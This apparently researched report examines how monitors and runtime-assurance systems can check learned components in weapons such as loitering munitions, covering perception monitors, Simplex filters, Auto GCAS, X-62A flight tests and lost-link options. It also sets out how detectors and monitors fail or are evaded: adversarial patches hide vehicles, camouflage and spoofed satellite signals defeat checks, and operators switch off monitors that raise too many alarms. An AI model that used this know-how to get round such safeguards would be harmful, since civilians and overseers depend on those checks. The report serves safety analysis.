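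This method cannot catch some errors because the misclassified object is not unusual. *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (2025) points out that many European-made military trucks, such as those from Iveco, Tatra and Kamaz, share a chassis and cab with civilian models. A civilian Kamaz closely resembles the training images of a military one, so a monitor would not reject it.

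Detectors can also miss an object completely. If the network draws no box around a group of people beside a tank, a monitor that only checks boxes cannot flag the error. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that the two most common scores used to evaluate out-of-distribution detectors do not count these misses, so a monitor can score well in tests even when the detector misses every unknown object in an image.

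### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and comes with a statistical guarantee. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, sets out the procedure, which in its simplest form has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on.
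2. For each image, compute $s = 1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's score for the correct label.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate $\alpha$ and sort the values of $s$. The threshold $\hat q$ is the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose score is at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the set includes every label scoring at least 0.3. A vehicle that scores 0.55 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.40 for "truck" gets both labels, and the munition can hold fire until a closer image leaves only one. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses a different method for air defence, but its classifier can also output more than one label, such as "bomber or civilian airliner", until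 more evidence arrives.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one at least as often as the user specifies, such as 90% of the time. Pourkamali-Anaraki tried it on drone footage of seven kinds of scene, including floods, fires and ploughing, and found that it gave useful sets even with few labelled images. Temperature scaling did not consistently make the sets smaller.

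However, the guarantee holds only if images in the field come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The tractor, with its score of 0.98, would get a set containing only "armoured vehicle". *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee can fail even if only the proportions of the classes change, because it is an average over all of them. If ambulances make up 2% of the calibration images, the sets could omit the correct label for every ambulance and still contain the correct label for 90% of images overall. The guarantee would then no longer hold for a unit that moved to a town where ambulances are much more common.

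Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recovered some of the lost reliability on standard image collections by adjusting the threshold using unlabelled images from the new setting (*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*). But the sets of possible labels grew larger, so a weapon that needs a single label would hold fire more often.

### Agreement between sensors

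A second sensor provides information that the first network never had. A plywood tank may look real to an ordinary camera but lacks a warm engine, so a thermal camera can expose it unless the enemy has added a heater. If each sensor wrongly flags 2% of harmless objects and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.04% of them.

Requiring sensors to agree also means that more targets are missed. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of YOLO, a widely used detector, from two generations to find flying drones, as an air-defence gun must. They used three public collections of thermal images. Even the best version missed more than 40% of the drones. Misses were more common when the drone was very small, when it flew in front of buildings, and during *thermal crossover*, when an object is about as warm as its background.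 The choice of training images affected the results more than the size or generation of the network. If an ordinary camera finds 95% of targets and a thermal one finds 60%, a system that requires both to agree finds about 57%.

The errors may not be independent either, since fog can degrade both cameras at once. Published tests provide little evidence about this, because most developers build and test their systems in clear air. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that a leading collection of drone videos contains only footage shot in clear conditions, including the footage shot at night.

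Designers also have to decide how a weapon should interpret a missing signal. During the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry found several causes, including the Patriot's classification rules and the Tornado's lack of an identification signal. Patriot's rules were hand-written, but designers would face the same choice with a learned component. A missing signal is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transmitter.

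Extra sensors cannot catch every mistake. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to Air Force Times. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Cameras and radar could have confirmed that a building stood there. A check against independent records might have helped. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal for software that compares targets with public maps and flags anomalies for people to review.

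### Plausibility over time

A monitor can also test whether successive images are physically plausible. If a target's estimated position changes by $d$ metres between images taken $\Delta t$ seconds apart, its implied speed is $d/\Delta t$. For the ten-metre jump described earlier, that is 300 metres a second. The monitor can also check size. Once the munition has the distance to the target, it can convert pixels to metres and reject an object identified as a tank if it is only three metres long.

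A monitor can also check an object's label against its motion. *That person moves like a car*, a 2023 security paper cited by *AdvSerial* (2026), uses consistency across space and time to detect attacks that make a system mislabel objects. If the detector labels an object a pedestrian but the object moves like a car, the monitor raises an alarm.

These checks suit brief faults, such as a flickering label, a corrupted image or a tracker that jumps from one vehicle to another, but they do little against persistent errors. Thirty images of one tractor taken within a second are nearly identical, so a network that mislabels the first will probably mislabel the rest and satisfy a rule that requires the same label in 25 of 30 images. A parked tractor also has no motion for the monitor to check, and it may be close in size to a small armoured vehicle.

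### Snow, new terrain and deception

Apart from the radar study by Flynn and colleagues, most recent work on military-type imagery measures how often detectors fail without testing whether a monitor would notice. The failure rates still indicate how many errors a monitor would have to catch.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on new footage that no developer could have used for training. The team came from European research institutes and arms companies. The 80 videos showed people and civilian and military vehicles, including T-72 tanks, in snow in Norway and rain in France. The study scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0% to 100% and falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. The best detector scored 29% when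 the box it drew around an object had to overlap the true box by at least half. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector scored above 10% for small objects seen from the air. "Small" means fewer than 1,024 pixels, and a tank may well be that small when a munition begins its dive.

These scores exaggerate the danger somewhat, since some boxes counted as wrong only because they left out a tank's gun barrel. But they also understate it, because the researchers merged tanks and cars into a single "vehicle" class, so the detectors never had to tell them apart. Extra training on civilian drone images raised one detector's score on aerial views from 17.5% to 27.1% but cut its score on ground-level views from 26.9% to 18.9%. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that developers still need real military images.

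Moving to a new region has similar effects. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to create training images resembling a new region. This improved average precision by 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone, but it requires some images of the new region in advance, which a brigade may not have.

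An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used printed patterns to hide cars from an aerial detector. In outdoor tests, the most robust pattern cut the detector's vehicle-presence score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The detector was an older model and the researchers had full access to it, so this is close to a best case for the attacker. Most of the monitors above cannot catch this kind of deception, because they check the detector's labels and a detector that misses a vehicle produces no label for it.

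Ordinary camouflage may be enough to make automatic targeting fail. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

### Project Maven's accuracy

The best-known military figures come from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite images. They vary widely:

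- About 80% for people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.
- About 60% for tanks, against 84% for soldiers, and 30% in snow. Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* credits these figures to Bloomberg, which reported them in 2024.
- 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle and not dusty yellow ground. These come from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reviewed in *Point, click, destroy*. Manson also describes trouble with tanks that had lost their turrets.

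The drop in unfamiliar conditions is consistent across these accounts, but their figures are hard to use for anything else. None of them gives a false alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate what share of Maven's alarms are right. They also omit the system's confidence, so unlike Simpson's account, they can't be used to assess calibration.

By 2024 one command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, and people still review the labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. CSIS also reports that performance has improved dramatically, but it gives no new accuracy figure, and its main evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image-recognition models, has introduced formal evaluation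 criteria and had accredited two models by late 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Its director told GovCIO Media that the agency now has many models tailored to different situations. That should reduce errors caused by new terrain, but someone could also pick the wrong model.

### Cummings's warning from self-driving cars

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that weapons will handle uncertainty well. Armed forces rarely publish their failures, so *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) examines crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, often after the self-driving car had braked for an obstacle that may not have existed. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by others, 10% involved missed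 objects and 7% involved poor planning. Developers had anticipated only the last two categories, which together made up 17% of the crashes.

One crash in San Francisco that year is relevant to sensor agreement because the car's sensors worked but its software mishandled their data. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car's camera had detected the pedestrian and its accelerometers registered the collision, but the software did not keep track of the person once they were out of view, so the car dragged them about 20 feet as it pulled over.

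Cummings makes an even stronger case against generative AI, calling it highly unsuitable for weapons because such models invent answers, may respond differently to the same input, reason poorly about space and mathematics, and cannot reliably check whether they have done a task correctly. Developers are nevertheless trying them on related tasks. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) applies such a model to radar images of military vehicles, and Maven uses language models to help analysts, but not to steer munitions.

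Part of this case is out of date. Cummings's evidence on spatial reasoning includes tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the claim that generative AI cannot reliably solve mathematical problems no longer holds. The points about inconsistent answers and self-checking are stronger, because a more capable model can still give a wrong answer with high confidence about a blurred vehicle. The crash figures are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so they show how the cars fail but not how often. Being hit from behind is only indirect evidence of a false detection, since a cautious car may brake for something real.

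The best reply to Cummings is that a weapon with a learned component could be worth having if it misidentified fewer targets than people do, even if it was not perfect. Lawfare cites an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Commanders can also restrict the weapon to simple settings. Luke Cropsey, a US Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that narrow uses let operators judge what the results should look like and catch the AI's mistakes. A munition over a field can also often hold fire at little risk, whereas a car that brakes suddenly on a busy road may cause a crash.

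This reply works for a weapon that hunts warships on the open sea. It is much weaker for one that hunts vehicles near a village, where the unexpected actions that confused the cars are common. It also depends on evidence that the weapon makes fewer errors than people do, and the published Maven figures for tanks suggest the opposite. Cummings asks for physical tests that could supply that evidence, and does not call for a ban.

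### The cost of holding fire too often

A monitor that rejects every input would prevent all wrongful attacks, but it would also block legitimate ones, so designers must decide how cautious to make it. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) groups errors by whether the system accepted or rejected the input. If the system accepted it, it may have accepted something unknown or confused two known classes. If the system rejected it, the only possible error is that it should have accepted it.

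A simple calculation shows how to weigh these errors. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a valid target, $C_w$ the cost of a wrongful attack and $C_m$ the cost of missing a valid target. Attacking has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)\,C_w < p\,C_m$, which gives

$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

If a wrongful attack near a village is 19 times as bad as a miss, the weapon should attack only when $p$, the probability that the target is valid, is above 0.95. For a ship's gun facing a possible missile, a miss may be four times as bad as firing at something harmless, which lowers the limit to 0.2. Both limits assume that $p$ is calibrated. In Simpson's experiment, a stated probability of 0.9 corresponded to a true probability of 0.25, which is above the ship's limit but far below the limit near a village.

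Frequent checks make needless rejections more likely. A ten-second dive at 30 images a second gives a monitor 300 chances to abort. If it wrongly rejects 1% of images, independently each time, only about 5% of valid attacks will reach their target. Designers can require ten rejections in a row before an abort, but this delays the response by a third of a second and misses brief faults. Handing control to a simpler backup instead of aborting saves some of the valid attacks that would otherwise be lost.

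Like a fallback triggered by jamming, an overcautious monitor gives the enemy an easy defence, because an odd paint scheme or a smoke generator may be enough to make the munition hold fire. The brigade then has to launch more munitions for the same result, and each extra launch adds a risk of error.

Operators may respond by disabling the safeguard. The US Naval Postgraduate School report *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) warns that frequent alarms tire people and that operators may ignore or disable systems they do not trust. In tests of AI assistants for fighter jets, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A crew that has watched a monitor reject several obvious tanks has a similar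 reason to turn it off, and the munition would then have no safeguard against mistaking a tractor for a tank.

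## How can simpler software overrule a learned component?

In *runtime assurance*, simple, verified software takes over from a more complex controller when a vehicle is about to break a safety limit. The complex controller can be a neural network or a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

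*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the technique. The system only had to calculate that the jet would soon hit the ground and that one standard manoeuvre could still prevent this. It did not need to work out why the jet was diving.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the mid-1990s. It has four parts:

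- a primary controller, which does the task but is too complex to verify fully
- a backup controller, which does much less but which engineers can verify
- a monitor, which predicts whether the vehicle is about to leave its safe limits
- a switching rule, which decides whose command reaches the motors and control surfaces.

Suppose the brigade buys a newer munition in which a neural network also does the steering. The network proposes a steering command many times a second. The monitor calculates where the munition would be a moment later if it followed that command, and whether the backup could still keep it within its limits from there. If so, the network's command goes through; otherwise, the switching rule sends the backup's command.

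The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within a limit but already unable to avoid crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer stop in time. Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance and store them, which makes the check fast. However, these states are hard to work out for complicated vehicles, and the stored set often excludes states that are safe. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre on board at every step, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches.

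Designers must also decide when the network gets control back. If it gets control back immediately, control may switch repeatedly between the network and the backup and wear out the moving parts. If the backup keeps control until an operator approves the return, the munition may spend a long time away from its task.

Runtime assurance is attractive for learned components mainly because the safety argument does not depend on how the network works. Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switching rule, and need not repeat that work each time they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. Runtime assurance also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack, so they advise against it wherever a simple controller could do the whole job.

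### A drone approaching a boundary

A *geofence* is a boundary that exists only as coordinates in software, such as the edge of the search area that the operator marked on the map. Suppose a drone flies straight at one at 30 metres a second. Its monitor and motors need half a second to respond, and it can then brake at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 5} = 15 + 90 = 105 \text{ metres}$$

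The monitor must therefore start the stop 105 metres before the boundary. That figure has no slack in it, so any error carries the drone over the line:

| What differs from the design | Distance past the boundary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 m |
| The drone is 10 m closer to the boundary than its navigation indicates | 10 m |
| The delay is 1 second | 15 m |
| A tailwind cuts braking to 4 m/s² | 22.5 m |
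| All three | 47.5 m |

Designers can add a buffer, but it reduces the usable space. In a search area one kilometre square, a drone that begins to stop 105 metres from the edge can fly at full speed in any direction over 62% of the area. If the monitor triggers the stop at 153 metres to cover all three errors, that share falls to 48%. An enemy who learns the rule can also park just outside the boundary.

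Many loitering munitions have wings and cannot brake in the air, so their backup manoeuvre has to be a turn. The radius of a level turn is $v^2/(g\tan\phi)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ is the bank angle. At 30 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 92 metres. With the half-second delay, a munition flying straight at the boundary needs about 107 metres to turn away, plus whatever distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

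A spoofed satellite signal can shift the measured position by hundreds of metres, more than any practical buffer can cover. If the monitor gets its position from the same receiver as the network, both will be wrong. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the safety software ran independently of the unverified autopilot. That protects against a fault in the autopilot, but protecting against spoofing also requires an independent source of position, such as a camera that matches the ground to a stored map.

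### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* lets the software intervene earlier and more gently. Engineers define a number $h$ that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the vehicle has room to spare and zero when only the strongest correction will still work. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

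$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is a function that grows with $h$ and equals zero when $h$ does. In words, the margin may shrink fast while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the network proposed.

For the drone, ignoring the delay, the margin is the distance to the boundary minus the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. Suppose engineers let the margin shrink by at most half its current size per second. At 30 metres a second, this has the following effects:

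- At 150 metres from the boundary, the margin is 60 metres and may shrink by 30 metres a second. That is the rate at a steady speed, so the drone may carry on but not accelerate.
- At 120 metres, the margin is 30 metres and may shrink by only 15 metres a second, so the drone must brake at half strength.
- At 90 metres, the margin is zero and the drone must brake as hard as it can.

A Simplex switch would have left the drone alone until it was 90 metres away.

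Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 the US Air Force uses for experiments. Its backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. The filter blended the pilot's commands with the backup's and gave the backup a larger share as the margin shrank. In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The filter kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and out of a forbidden airspace in others.

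The jet exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The filter's mathematical guarantee applies only to its simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because the designers had chosen to leave the pilot some control there. A filter enforces only the limits its designers include, and in some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wings' angle to the airflow to prevent this. The tests don't show how the filter would handle a learned controller, which might push against the limits in ways that no pilot would.

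### Two standards

The standards body ASTM International published the first standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017. It follows the Simplex pattern and allows several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and staying out of no-fly zones. The 2021 edition also allows other kinds of filter, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

When a system has several backups, its switching rule needs an order of priority. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. That is sensible for a delivery drone, but an armed munition that crosses the geofence may enter a village, and crashing in an empty field could be the better outcome.

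IEEE 7009, from the engineers' association IEEE, applies more broadly to the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Its project aimed to let engineers measure and certify how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Both standards can help a manufacturer structure its evidence, but neither can supply a test for whether a vehicle is a lawful target. A munition could attack a tractor while staying within every flight limit under F3269.

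### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the student pilot. It compares the jet's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the terrain, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

Auto GCAS's designers required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can interrupt it or switch it off. The order reflects how pilots would react to a *nuisance activation*, in which the system takes over when there is no danger. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

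To find out what counts as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Designers used the results to decide that an activation is not a nuisance if Auto GCAS acts with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers but gives less protection.

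*Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already passed the first figure and is close to the second. The count excludes nuisance activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't be turned into a success rate. Still, saving an unconscious pilot from a dive is unusually direct evidence that a safeguard works.

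Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it relies on fails, because a pull-up based on bad data could itself cause a crash. This is reasonable in a jet, where the pilot is still there to fly, but it would work badly in a munition. If a munition's geofence monitor shut down after a navigation fault, the munition would carry on with no boundary unless its designers had given it a separate fallback for that case.

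### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The most demanding public test of runtime assurance around a learned component also took place on the X-62A. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reports in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that developers working for the agency loaded air-combat software on to the jet in December 2022. In September 2023 a learned controller flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

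Automatic "safety trips" and a safety pilot backed up the learned controller. Engineers had proved the trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged for these flights. According to The Air Current, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told the publication that every flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

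The second safeguard was the safety pilots, who could disconnect the AI at any time. They never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is encouraging, but the account omits how often the automatic trips fired. Without that number, nobody can judge how well the learned controller would have flown alone.

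The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. Nobody could fully verify a new neural network and thousands of lines of code in one night. The team could accept this pace because the trips did not change, which is good practical support for the Simplex argument.

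Updates have since become quicker. In a 2026 project that trained the jet's AI to evade missiles, engineers developed, debugged and tested updates within hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). In August, the company announced in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) that the AI had flown 27 intercepts over eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor that tracked a real T-38 jet. Earlier tests had given the AI simulated target data.

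Live sensors introduce errors that flight limits cannot catch. If the sensor locked on to the wrong aircraft, the AI could intercept that aircraft without approaching any limit on altitude, speed or g-force. The X-62A also depends on a person in the cockpit to take control after a safety trip, a backup that a munition lacks.

### Do learned controllers come to depend on the filter?

When a network learns by trial and error behind a safety filter, its training may never include what happens without the filter. If the filter always brakes before a collision, the network gets no feedback that would teach it to brake. This matters if the filter later fails or an operator turns it off.

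Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested this by training 880 controllers in simulation. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They repeated each set-up with ten random starting points and then tested every controller both with its filter and without it. In some set-ups the controller lost points during training whenever the filter had to intervene. These are the average success rates for one common training method and one type of Simplex filter:

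| Task | Penalty for interventions? | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence was severe in two-dimensional docking and absent in the pendulum task. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not reliably prevent it. Whether a controller became dependent was partly luck, since identical set-ups with different random starting points gave different results. Training without a filter and penalising the controller for breaking the limits worked best overall. Developers can do this safely only in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

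There is little later evidence. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers for a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor drone, and rewarded them for going longer between commands. Without the filter, the average interval between commands fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and the cart and quadrotor strayed much further from their targets. But the comparison removed both the filter and the penalty for triggering it, so it shows that the two together helped, not that the controllers had become dependent in Hamilton's sense. In one variant of the pendulum task, the filter intervened in 80.6% of steps, so the backup was controlling the pendulum most of the time.

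These are small simulated problems, and a weapon's controller might behave differently. They still weaken the claim that engineers can retrain a network without repeating their safety work. The filter's proof still holds after retraining, but a network that flew well without the filter before an update may not do so afterward. Testers could catch this by flying each new version in a simulator with the filter off, and by counting how often the filter intervenes when it is on.

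### Why no simple check exists for a lawful target

Runtime assurance works when checking a command is much easier than choosing one. For example, a monitor can predict whether a jet will hit the ground using a map, an altimeter and some arithmetic, which is much easier than winning a dogfight. The monitor can measure everything it needs without relying on the component it is checking.

The condition "this is a lawful target" meets almost none of these requirements. No instrument measures it. The munition's best information about whether an object is a tank is the network's own output, so a monitor that relies on that output checks the network against itself. Engineers also cannot write a simple, verified program to do the checking, which is why they trained a network. The perception monitors described earlier can catch some errors, but they are statistical, and several are themselves learned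 components.

Even when a target is correctly labelled as a tank, attacking it may be unlawful because the crew is surrendering or because the strike would kill too many civilians for the military advantage it brings. These judgements depend on facts outside the image. The filter also has no gradual measure, like the distance to a fence, of how close the munition is to an unlawful attack.

Kroll and Berzins argue that engineers who bound a learned component can sometimes make the strong claim that all behaviour within those bounds is safe. But the claim depends on what "safe" means for that system, and on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true. Altitude limits are easier to justify because "safe" has a clear meaning and the height of the ground doesn't change.

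### Limits around the attack

Simple code can restrict where, when and how often the weapon attacks, though it cannot verify the target. Verified software could control the arming signal and withhold it unless all of these limits are met. The network could not then arm the warhead outside them, however confident its output.

An approved area is the most useful of these limits because it changes which vehicles the network examines. With 600 civilian vehicles in the original search area, more than half of the network's candidates were civilian. If the operator can draw the area around fields that hold the same six armoured vehicles and only 30 civilian ones, the same network will flag on average 5.7 armoured vehicles and 0.3 civilian ones. About 95% of its candidates will then be correct, without any change to the network. The limit does not protect a farmer inside the area, and it helps only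 if the armoured vehicles are still there.

A time window limits how outdated the reconnaissance can become, and a clock is easy to verify. At 30 kilometres an hour, an armoured vehicle covers 10 kilometres in the twenty minutes between the sighting and the launch, and another 15 during a thirty-minute search. Limiting the search to five minutes would cut that 15 kilometres to 2.5. But a clock cannot detect whether the tanks have left or a bus has arrived.

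A target list's usefulness depends on what it contains. For a fixed site such as a radar station, code can compare the aim point with approved coordinates. This catches a munition that has strayed but not a mistake in the list. If the reports about the school in Minab are right, the missile went to the coordinates it was given, and a comparison with the approved list would have found nothing wrong. A list of target types, such as "armoured vehicle", is a weaker check because the network decides which objects belong to each type. A list of places not to strike can protect hospitals and schools at known addresses, but it can't protect ambulances on the road because their locations change.

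A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage without making any single attack more accurate. Suppose the brigade launches 20 munitions into the original search area and each attacks one candidate at random. About ten would hit civilian vehicles. If the software allows only four attacks before people review the results, the expected number before the review is two. The pause is especially valuable because all the munitions carry the same network, so people can learn from the first few strikes how the rest are likely to perform. However, the same rule could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. If the ship's gun may engage only ten objects and the enemy fires twelve missiles, the limit stops the gun while two are still coming.

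An override can also cause harm. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel), a safety specialist at the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command recommends *system-theoretic process analysis*, a method that looks for hazards even where no part has failed. It considers whether a command could be unsafe because it is missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) was the first work to apply the method to a neural network controller bounded by runtime assurance.

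Late in the example munition's dive, all four are possible. If the filter detects a crossed boundary two seconds before impact and turns the munition away, the munition may miss the tractor in the field and hit the farmhouse beside it. Designers need a rule for when an override should stop steering the munition and only keep the warhead from exploding. That rule works only if the fuze can still respond. Mutuel's office expects to see release requests only for AI whose decisions can be overridden.

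## What should a weapon do when it loses contact or navigation?

An operator can override a munition only while a radio link connects them. If that link fails, which is called a *lost link*, the munition follows the instructions its designers and crew stored on board. It may also lose navigation, meaning it can no longer reliably estimate its position. If only navigation fails, an operator with live video can often steer the munition. If only the link fails, the munition can fly home or continue to stored coordinates. If both fail, it may be unable to find its way home or to those coordinates.

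Short interruptions to the link are routine. Uncrewed aircraft normally circle until it returns, which usually happens soon, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). Designers still have to decide what the aircraft should do if the link doesn't return.

### Seven options

The table compares the main options for the example munition, which is searching for armoured vehicles near a village.

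| Option | Danger to civilians | Danger to friendly forces | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Low, but the munition must still come down somewhere | Low, unless they need the attack to protect them | High if the target is about to attack or escape |
| Loiter until the link returns | Low while the battery lasts | Low | Small if the link returns soon |
| Return | Low over fields, higher if the route crosses the village | High: a warhead flies towards the launch crew and may reveal their position | High, but the brigade keeps the munition |
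| Land | Medium: somebody may find the warhead | Medium: a team must recover it, or the enemy may | High |
| End the flight | Depends on what is below | Low away from their own positions | High: the munition is lost |
| Continue to an approved target | Low to medium: people may have entered the blast area | Low if the approval is recent | Lowest |
| Continue searching | Highest, because most vehicles there are civilian | High if friendly vehicles are nearby | Low |

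Holding fire determines only what the warhead does, so designers must also choose how the weapon moves. A munition might hold fire, circle for two minutes, fly home if the link is still down, and ditch in a chosen field if its battery runs low.

Vehicles on land and at sea can also stop. A ground robot can switch off its motors where it is, although it may then block a road while carrying explosives. A boat can stop its engine, but wind and currents will still move it.

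### Fuel, phase of flight, payload and place

The best option changes during a single flight. Suppose the munition loses its link 20 kilometres from home with 25 minutes of battery left. It flies at 30 metres a second into a headwind of 10, so it needs almost 17 minutes to get back. If the designers want a reserve of three minutes, the time it can spend waiting for the link is

$$t_{\text{wait}} = t_{\text{battery}} - \frac{D}{v-w} - t_{\text{reserve}} = 25 - 16.7 - 3 \approx 5 \text{ minutes}$$

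where $D$ is the distance home, $v$ the airspeed and $w$ the headwind. In still air it could wait about 11 minutes. With only 15 minutes of battery left, it could not get home against this wind at all, and ditching would be better than trying. A fixed rule such as "circle for ten minutes, then return" would therefore work on some flights and crash the munition on others.

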